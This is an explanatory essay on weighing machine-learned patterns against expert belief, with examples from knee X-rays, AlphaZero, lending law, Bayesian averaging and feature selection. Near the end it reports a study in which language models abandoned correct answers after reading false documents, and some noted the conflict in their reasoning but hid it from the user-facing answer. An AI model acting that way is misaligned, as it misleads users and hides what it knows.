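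Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Their knees may be worse in ways that the usual grading doesn't capture, or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, may make the same damage hurt more. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can only help with causes inside the knee.

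Radiologists usually grade knee X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. A model trained to reproduce the grade would also miss whatever the scale misses. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021).

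The Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, supplied 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, one for each knee at each visit. Patients rated their pain on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Radiologists still contributed to the training, because the network also had to predict their grade and 18 other features, such as bone spurs. But the team chose between versions of the network only by how well they predicted pain.

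To measure how much of the racial gap each severity score could account for, the team fitted this equation:

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here *group* indicates whether the patient is Black, and *severity* is either the radiologists' grade or the network's score. The size of *b* is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients with the same severity. The team repeated the calculation for income and education.

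| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal radiologists' grade | Gap at equal network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). Neither predicted an individual's pain well. The grade explained 10% of the variation between observations, and the network's score explained 16%.

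The network might have recognised race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, which would also shrink the gap. Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so the network detects more than social group. It could still be combining real signs of damage with signs of race, in which case the 43% would be too high.

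Pierson and colleagues also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that signs of being Black go with more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. They credit the improvement to diversity, which would make sense if some kinds of damage are more common in Black patients. Some of it could also come from recognising race.

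Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) gave a reason for caution, using X-rays from the same study. According to Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where Schilling works, they trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients avoided each. But nobody thinks that eating beans changes how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the networks had presumably detected something else that varies with diet, such as sex or the clinic that took the image. Murphy, in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, quotes the team's view that discovery with such a network requires far more proof than a correlation found in an image.

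Pierson and colleagues had tested for several shortcuts of this kind. Before any adjustment, a one-point difference in the network's prediction was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. Adjusting for clinic, visit, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and several other factors reduced this to 0.77 points. They also tested the network on each of the study's five sites after training it on the other four. On average, it explained 13% of the variation in pain at the site it had not seen, more than the 10% explained by the grade.

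The researchers could not say what the network had found in the knee. The features radiologists had recorded explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, but adjusting for them didn't weaken the score's link with pain. However, radiologists had recorded most of these features only for patients who developed visible osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the unexplained signal may therefore be something a radiologist would have noticed if asked to look for it.

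One candidate is soft-tissue damage, which doctors normally assess with MRI. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer such damage from ordinary X-rays. This could help explain how a network predicts pain, but it probably doesn't explain the racial gap. In the 22% of observations for which Pierson and colleagues had MRI scores, the scores for cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow accounted for 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 52%.

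### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A pattern is easier to check in chess, where the rules decide who wins. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. McGrath and colleagues found that its network had nonetheless developed many concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

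To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. For every position along the way, its network produces a long list of internal values, z. Schut and colleagues compared the positions in the chosen continuation (z⁺) with those in an inferior one (z⁻). They then searched for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfied this condition at every step t:

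v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so a valid v describes a concept that is stronger in the chosen plan than in the alternative. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

The team filtered the candidates for usefulness and then for novelty, which left about 17 of every 1,000. To test usefulness, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of candidates passed. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The novelty check is indirect because it shows what is missing from a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network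 represents them, rather than what is missing from human knowledge.

Four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of ranked players then took part in an experiment. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

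| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the concepts and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. This weakness let White give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the provocation clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two afterwards.

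Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because their scores imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With that larger error, the gain is still probably not due to chance, but its true size could be from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles.

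The study also had no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have encouraged the players to try stranger moves in general, without teaching them any specific concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. The scoring may also have hidden some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. Nobody tested whether the players went on to win more games.

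### Evidence that a strange pattern is real

A pattern can show that experts are wrong only if the outcome doesn't depend on their opinion. If radiologists' grades are used as the correct answers, a network that disagrees with the radiologists is wrong by definition. A model can do better than the experts when the outcome is patients' reported pain, a biopsy result, death or the result of a game. These outcomes can also have faults. For example, two patients in equal pain may score it differently.

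The pattern also has to hold in new data, because a program that tests many patterns will find some by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 patterns, of which 20 are real. If the test detects 80% of real patterns and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, the program will report 16 real patterns and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the patterns it reports will be real. Repeating the test on independent data would leave about 13 real patterns and two or three false ones.

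The second dataset must come from somewhere else, or it may contain the same shortcuts. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) also trained networks to predict knee pain, using more than 50,000 X-rays, but these X-rays also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Even if their networks behaved like the earlier one, this would not be an independent replication. Pierson and colleagues say that their findings need validation in other populations.

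A prospective test is stricter because researchers fix the model and record its predictions before the outcomes occur. The knee study had some evidence of this type, though from existing records. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

Predicting pain is different from knowing whom to treat. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that used the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade to decide who might be eligible for knee replacement. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, since they didn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit. A trial could test whether these patients benefit by randomly offering surgery to some of those with severe pain, a bad network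 score and a mild grade.

If experts perform better after learning a pattern, that is evidence that the pattern applies beyond the cases in which the program found it. They should be compared with experts who study equally good examples of something else. Schut and colleagues made this comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but not when teaching the grandmasters. If experts failed to learn a pattern, that would prove little, because a real pattern may be too complicated for people to use.

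### Using what nobody can explain

These tests can confirm that a pattern holds without showing why. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that this is often enough in medicine. His argument has four steps:

1. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and are right to. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
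2. Theories about how diseases and treatments work are incomplete and often wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment helps.
3. Careful testing of results is what justifies using a treatment.
4. Researchers can test a model's results carefully too.

London concludes that doctors may rely on an accurate model that nobody can explain, and that preferring a less accurate one because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

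Medical history supports the second step. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

The fourth step is more open to objection. A drug trial tests an action by giving the drug to some patients and not to others, whereas the usual test of a model only compares its forecasts with what happened. The pneumonia models forecast deaths well, but using them to decide admissions would have been dangerous. The comparison with aspirin therefore works only if someone has tested how the model affects decisions, for instance in a trial where some doctors use it and others don't.

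Models may also be less stable than drugs, since something like a new X-ray machine can change a model's output. People who know which features a model uses can predict some of these failures. A defender of London's view could answer that drugs also work differently in different patients, and that hospitals can retest a model whenever their equipment or patients change. This is a fair answer if the hospital does retest the model and can notice the change in time.

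Another objection is that good average results don't give the person affected by a decision a reason for it. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, points out that human decisions are opaque too. Nobody can trace the processes in a judge's brain, yet people accept that a judge gave a lenient sentence because the offender seemed remorseful. Zerilli argues that an explanation of this kind can often justify an automated decision, even if it is incomplete and doesn't reproduce the calculation, as long as it tracks how the system behaves. For example, if a bank said it refused a loan because of low income, but its model would also have refused the same applicant with a high income, the explanation would fail.

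### Reasons that lenders have to give

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that turns down an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the official commentary, if the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose these factors even if their relationship to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant; the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

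The rule therefore favours faithful reasons over plausible ones. A lender whose model marked somebody down for an old car can't give "insufficient income" as the reason just because it sounds more sensible. The rule also affects the choice between types of Shapley values. Observational Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and a lender that listed such a feature would be citing a factor its system never scored.

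Selbst and Barocas observe that laws of this kind deal almost entirely with inscrutability. The applicant learns that the car's age affected the decision, but not whether it should have. Regulation B does require statistical evidence in one situation. Lenders may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a scoring system only if the system is empirically derived and statistically sound, and even then they can't count old age against anyone. To meet this standard, lenders need evidence that the system predicts repayment, but they don't have to show that its factors seem reasonable.

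The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

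The court ruled that people in this position have a right to know the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula does not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

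An explanation of that kind would let the customer find and dispute a wrong entry in the data, but it would not show whether the pattern behind the rating is real. Checking the pattern would require comparing the company's ratings with how often customers later failed to pay, and a single customer has no access to those records.

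## How much weight an expert's belief should get against the data

Independent outcomes can settle a dispute over a pattern, but they aren't always available. For example, nobody could observe how the pneumonia patients would have fared at home. A hospital without such outcomes still has to choose a number for the asthma term, with only an expert's belief and an estimate from imperfect data. Bayesian averaging is the standard way to combine the two.

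### Averaging by precision

The method treats the belief and the estimate as two measurements of the same quantity. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

combined estimate = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the expert's best guess and its standard deviation, and m₂ and s₂ are the estimate from the data and its standard deviation. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if both uncertainties follow a normal curve and the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

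Suppose the quantity is asthma's effect on the log odds of death for pneumonia patients who go untreated. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expert believes the effect is +0.5, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.65, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In other words, the expert is about 95% sure that the effect lies between 0 and 1. The hospital's records give −0.3, which multiplies the odds by 0.74, with a standard error of 0.1. The expert's precision is 1/0.0625, or 16, and the data's precision is 1/0.01, or 100. The combined estimate is

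(16 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.3) / 116 = −0.19

The expert gets 16/116 of the weight, or 14%, and the hospital concludes that asthma protects untreated patients.

That conclusion is wrong because the standard error covers only the luck of which patients happened to be in the records. It doesn't cover the possibility that treatment distorted the estimate for all of them. To allow for this, the analyst adds a second term to the variance of the data:

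s₂² = (standard error)² + (standard deviation of the bias)²

If the bias could go in either direction and has a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 and the data's precision drops from 100 to 3.8. The combined estimate becomes +0.34, with 81% of the weight on the expert. Collecting more patients shrinks the 0.01 but not the 0.25, so even with unlimited data the expert would get 80% of the weight.

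| Standard deviation of the bias | Expert's weight | Combined estimate | Expert's weight with unlimited data | Combined estimate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | −0.19 | 0% | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 24% | −0.11 | 14% | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 44% | +0.06 | 39% | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 81% | +0.34 | 80% | +0.34 |
| 1.0 | 94% | +0.45 | 94% | +0.45 |

In this example the suspected bias matters far more than the sample size, so a statistician can't answer the doctors' objection by pointing to the thousands of patients in the database. The two sides only need to agree on whether the standard deviation of the bias is above or below about 0.17, the point at which the combined estimate changes sign.

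The doctors specifically suspected that extra care had made asthma look safer than it is. An analyst can account for the direction of that bias by correcting the estimate before averaging. If the doctors expected the extra care to have lowered the estimate by 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected estimate would be +0.3 with a precision of 10, and the combined estimate would be +0.42. The corrected estimate would then be roughly consistent with the expert's belief.

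### Where an estimate of the bias could come from

Any estimate of the bias in the data needs support independent of the expert's belief, because an expert who supplies both can produce almost any answer. If the only reason to suspect bias is that the data contradict the expert, the calculation uses the same belief twice, and the assumption of unrelated errors fails.

One way to estimate the bias in a coefficient is to compare it across sites. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines "concept shift", which is how much a feature's link to the outcome changes from one place or population to another. If asthma's coefficient varied widely between hospitals, it would probably depend on local practice, and the spread would give a rough size for the bias. But the spread could understate the bias. If every hospital gives asthmatics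 the same extra care, the coefficient will be equally wrong everywhere and the spread will be close to zero.

Analysts can also estimate an effect they know to be zero. The networks that predicted bean-eating from knee X-rays were one such test, and their accuracy showed how much irrelevant information such images carry. A third source is past experience with similar questions. When researchers have compared hospital records with randomised trials of the same treatments, the typical difference between the results, beyond what chance would produce, is a reasonable starting estimate of the bias in the next set of records.

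The expert's figure and the data's differ by so much that one of the stated uncertainties is probably too small. If neither side had any hidden error, the difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.0625 + 0.01), or 0.27. The actual difference is 0.8, about three times as large, which should happen about three times in a thousand. The records may be biased or the expert may be overconfident, but the arithmetic cannot show which. With a bias of 0.5 in the records, raising the expert's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the expert's weight from 81% to 51% and the combined estimate to +0.11.

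### How reliable experts are

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed the few existing studies. These studies compared clinical prediction, in which a professional judges the facts of a case, with statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule turns the facts into a forecast. Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 studies from many fields. According to Meehl's preface to a later edition of his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, no more than 5% of them favoured the professionals. Many of the others were ties, so formulas did not win 95% of the time.

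Experts seem to fare better in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that clinical prediction rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. There was usually a trade-off between missing fewer cases and clearing more healthy people, and no rule did better than the doctors on both. The review covered few studies, and they tested rules as a replacement for a doctor's judgement rather than an aid to it.

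Both reviews compare forecasts for individual people, but the asthma dispute is about the effect of one feature. A doctor could forecast deaths less accurately than a formula and still be right that one of its terms is unsafe. Experts also contribute to the formulas, as the clinicians did in the pneumonia project. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that Meehl's results are evidence against unstructured judgement and that expertise is most reliable once somebody has turned it into explicit procedures. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, but their reading fits the evidence, since the less accurate method in these studies was a professional's overall impression of a case.

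The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of professional intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, began with opposite views of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. Goldfarb and colleagues cite similar conclusions by James Shanteau, who found expert competence strongest where problems can be broken into parts, answers can be checked and feedback is regular. They also cite Philip Tetlock, who found experts weak at long-range political prediction, where those conditions are missing.

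By this standard, the pneumonia doctors were well placed to judge how asthmatics fare in hospital, because they saw many such patients and learned within weeks who had survived. They were much less able to judge how asthmatics fare without treatment, because they hardly ever withheld it. Their belief about untreated patients had to rest on knowledge of how asthma affects the lungs. That knowledge may be good, but it isn't intuition trained by feedback, so a standard deviation of 0.25 would have to be justified by physiology rather than years of practice.

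The same person can therefore deserve different weights for different beliefs. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network of eight variables about lung disease, including smoking, tuberculosis and a recent visit to Asia. The paper imagines a lung specialist who knows how smoking causes disease but has no idea whether travel matters, and a generalist who has an opinion on every link but is often wrong. In the averaging formula, the specialist's belief about smoking would have a small standard deviation, and the belief about travel would have an infinite one, which gives it no weight. The generalist's beliefs would all have fairly large standard deviations.

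Lin and colleagues then asked 20 people to judge the causal links between pairs of these variables. Some answered confidently throughout, while others varied a lot from question to question. Lin and colleagues warn that confident answers aren't necessarily right, so an analyst shouldn't ask experts how sure they are and use the answer as the standard deviation. A better method is to ask each expert for ranges on questions with known answers and count how often the ranges contain the truth. If an expert's 95% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, they are about half as wide as they should be.

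Asking more experts adds little if they all make the same mistakes. In the asthma example with no allowance for bias, one expert got 14% of the weight. Four experts with the same belief and unrelated errors would together get 39%. But doctors learn from the same textbooks, so they may share errors. If each expert's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.15, the four together get only 18%. Asking more experts doesn't reduce the shared error, just as collecting more data doesn't reduce bias in the data.

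### Causal features against all features

Experts can also influence a model by choosing its features, and their choices are easier to test than a belief about one coefficient. A common argument is that experts should choose the causes of the outcome, because causes still predict it when circumstances change, unlike accidental correlations. Nastl and Hardt tested this argument in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

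For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the outcome hardly influences it. "Arguably causal" features included these and others that might be causes. Of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, 4 were causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking) and 17 were arguably causal, including those 4, obesity and diet. They classed six features, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

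The researchers trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. For example, the training data included no one from New England for the income models and no one from the South for the voting models. On all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate in both the familiar and the new groups, within the margin of error. Models limited to causal features lost no less accuracy in new groups. Even adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new groups on all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects.

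The strict selection was at a severe disadvantage. It kept 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, and on seven of the 16 tasks the resulting models did little more than give everyone the most common answer. The broader selection avoided most of this problem and did better than the strict one. Its drop in accuracy in new groups was indistinguishable from the full set's on 15 tasks, but it never beat the full set.

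A few misclassified features did not cause the result either. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random selections of features per task. Selections clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those selections had all dropped the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause.

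The theory behind causal features makes a narrower promise than this argument suggests. If the data include every direct cause, and the way those causes produce the outcome stays the same, a causal model has the smallest possible error in the worst case. It need not have the smallest error when the change is mild. Machlanski and colleagues demonstrate the difference with simulated data, and a simplified version shows where the balance tips:

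y = x + s × r + noise

Here x is a cause and r is a feature whose link to the outcome can change. The strength of that link is s, which equals 1 in the training data. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has variance 1, the average squared errors at a new site are as follows.

| Strength of the link (s) at the new site | Model with both features | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
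| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The link has to lose half its strength before dropping r helps. An expert who wants to remove r therefore needs a reason to think the link will weaken that much, beyond the fact that r isn't a cause.

Machlanski and colleagues use this reasoning to reply to Nastl and Hardt. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they found that many features labelled causal had the least stable links to the outcome. In the income data, these included place of birth and race. Many non-causal features had links that hardly changed, so a model lost reliable information by leaving them out. Machlanski and colleagues infer that some of the labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors distorted the links, and they object that nobody checked whether the links were stable before choosing the features.

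This explains the result, but it doesn't restore the case for having experts select features. Nastl and Hardt had written that their findings contradict only the idea that ordinary datasets satisfy the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. An expert choosing features for a real model would face the same missing factors and could make the same mistakes. Real causes can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

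A more damaging criticism is that the usual tests rarely include the kind of change experts worry about. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful, so a model that relies on shortcuts passes them easily. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that overall accuracy can hide coherent groups of cases where shortcuts do harm. Asthmatics could be such a group in the pneumonia data.

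Nastl and Hardt list predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where earlier research suggests causal methods could help. In that case, doctors had a specific reason to expect the asthma link to stop holding once patients went home. A general instruction to keep only causes would have been less useful, and might even have kept asthma in the model, since asthma does affect a patient's chances of survival.

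### Removing information and adding it

A study of nanoparticles by Li, Ting and Barnard (2022) points to the same conclusion as Nastl and Hardt's. *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models* reports that selecting features by hand, using domain knowledge, worsened performance. It suggests that scientists will often do better to train the model first and then check whether its explanation makes biological, chemical and physical sense. But lower accuracy doesn't prove that the experts chose badly, because they may have left out features that predict well in one dataset but that nobody can control in a laboratory.

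Experts seem to help more when they add information. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in October 2025 with 80 people in 29 teams and 17 prediction problems from six industries, including healthcare, insurance and banking. Teams could use any AI tools. Several healthcare entrants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and created features for how stable the signs were and how quickly they recovered. Some entrants in other fields added business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk, and reported better results than with standard methods.

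A flexible model with enough examples could learn from raw temperatures that 39°C is abnormal. An expert can add a feature that marks it as abnormal from the start, without removing any information the model might use. If the feature turns out to be useless, the model can largely ignore it, but it can't recover a useful feature that an expert has deleted.

Luo, Du and colleagues also tested AI systems working without human help on the same problems. On a scale where 1 means first place on every problem, the best team scored 0.860. The best AI system, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, scored 0.510 and would have come ninth. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 0.458 and would have come tenth. Given the task descriptions and the data, the AI systems mostly used standard methods and made little use of the images and documents that held much of the relevant information.

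The competition was designed to favour experts. The organisers invented the data and adjusted them until standard methods did badly, so the results can't show how often domain knowledge matters in practice. The coding agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 attempts at each. The teams also had AI assistance. The evidence for specific features comes mainly from the teams' own reports and code, not from experiments that removed one feature at a time. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Luo, Du and colleagues expect the gap may narrow.

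### Language models as substitute experts

A language model has learned much of what specialists have written, and it is cheaper to consult than a specialist. Lin and colleagues suggest using such models to simulate experts and propose causal links, to supplement human contributors. For the asthma example, an analyst would describe the feature and the outcome, ask the language model for a best guess and a standard deviation, and use them in the averaging formula in place of the doctor's. Statisticians call a belief used this way a prior. Analysts can also apply a prior during training by penalizing models that depart from it.

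A language model's best guess may be sensible, but its standard deviation is harder to obtain. Suppose an analyst rewords the question many times and gets answers that average +0.5 with a spread of 0.1. Using 0.1 as the standard deviation would give the language model as much weight as the hospital's records, before any allowance for bias, and the combined estimate would be +0.10. But the spread measures only how consistently the model answers. If medical papers share a mistake, the model can repeat it every time. The model's errors are also likely to overlap with the doctors', so treating the two as independent experts overstates the evidence.

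The second use is to look for odd patterns. The analyst gives the language model the curves and terms of an additive model and asks which conflict with medical knowledge. This needs no standard deviation, because a person investigates whatever the language model flags, and a false alarm wastes only some time. The asthma rule would be a poor test of the method because it is among the most frequently retold examples in the field, and a language model could recognise the story without being able to spot a similar fault in unfamiliar data. A better test would be to plant false patterns in a fitted model, then count how many the language model finds and how many sound patterns it flags by mistake.

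Some evidence suggests that language models don't judge as specialists do unless someone shows them how. Goldfarb and colleagues asked experts to assess the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. A leading model without expert guidance agreed with the experts much less than an automated judge built from the experts' written standards did, and rewording the model's instructions didn't close the gap. However, assessing news sources is very different from medicine, and Goldfarb and colleagues were testing their own product.

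A substitute expert also has to keep a well-founded belief when shown contrary evidence. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* by asking five leading models questions about health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each one, they generated a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer, showed it to the models and asked the question again.

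The models usually switched to the wrong answer. They mentioned that the document conflicted with what they had learned in only about a third of responses. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models pointed out the conflict least often for those documents. The models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their step-by-step reasoning but left it out of the answer, where a user would be more likely to see it.

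Every document in these tests was false, so a model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless for learning from new research. The documents were also written arguments, not tables of patient outcomes. Even so, the results are a reason for analysts to ask for a language model's belief before showing it the data. Otherwise its answer may repeat the pattern it was supposed to check, and the averaging formula would count the same records twice.

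## Choosing among equally accurate models

Several models often predict about equally well while relying on different features. The data then don't yield the single estimate needed for averaging with an expert's belief. Some researchers propose that experts pick the model whose explanation fits what they know, which would seem to avoid a choice between accuracy and domain knowledge.

### The Rashomon set

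The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set formally as

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, such as all linear models. L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases, and f_ref is a reference model. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε, often as a percentage of the reference model's error.

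For example, suppose an outcome y equals a feature A plus random noise with a variance of 1. A second feature, B, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with A. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table compares three linear models of y. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the cases and dividing the new error by the original error. A result of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error.

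| Prediction of y | Mean squared error | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 1.025 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 0.95B | 1.0975 | 1.00 | 2.64 |

All three models fall within a 10% tolerance, although one ignores B and another ignores A. A 5% tolerance excludes the one that ignores A. The model 2A − B, with an error of 1.10, also falls within the 10% tolerance, and in that model a higher B lowers the prediction. Accuracy within 10% therefore isn't enough to determine which feature drives y, or even whether B raises or lowers it.

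### A different model for each user

In *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models*, Li and Barnard (2024) recommend choosing among equally accurate models with the aim of "data-domain consistency", the extent to which domain knowledge agrees with the explanations people derive from models. They reason that a scientific study usually needs one explanation, so if many accurate models give different ones, most of those models must be misleading.

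Their main case is the nanoparticle model mentioned earlier, which uses simulations of palladium, gold and platinum particles that merge and grow at different temperatures. The table lists the five groups of users and the size of the feature set each wants.

| Feature set | Number of features | User | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 42 | Developer | Importance should depend only on the model and the data |
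| Controllable | 15 | Materials scientist | Features that a laboratory can control relate to physical properties |
| Structural | 24 | Materials scientist | Structure is essential |
| Processing | 3 | Engineer | Controlling some of the synthesis conditions will help |
| Experimental | 8 | Manufacturer | Concentrating on these features will save money |

Li and Barnard first trained a separate model on each set. Four of the five models fit well, so users who insist on their own features may end up without a usable model. The paper is unclear about which set failed. According to the main text, it was the experimental set, which had three features, but in the appendix only the processing set has three.

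They then searched for alternatives to a neural network with a mean absolute error of 0.03, accepting any model whose error was less than 5% higher (below 0.0315). Some of these relied more on HCP, a structural feature that indicates twinned particles that are mechanically harder. A materials scientist who expects structure to matter could choose one of them. Whether HCP should matter depends on what the model predicts, which the paper also describes inconsistently. The main text gives the target as formation energy, while the appendix gives it as the fractal dimension of the particle's surface, a measure of its complexity.

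The search shows that models with the desired explanation exist, but it doesn't show that they are better guides to making nanoparticles. Li and Barnard acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to evaluate a Rashomon set rigorously. The case for letting experts choose depends on three claims, each of which can be wrong: the models are equally accurate, the data therefore can't show which one is right, and experts know something that is missing from the data.

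### When equal accuracy is only apparent

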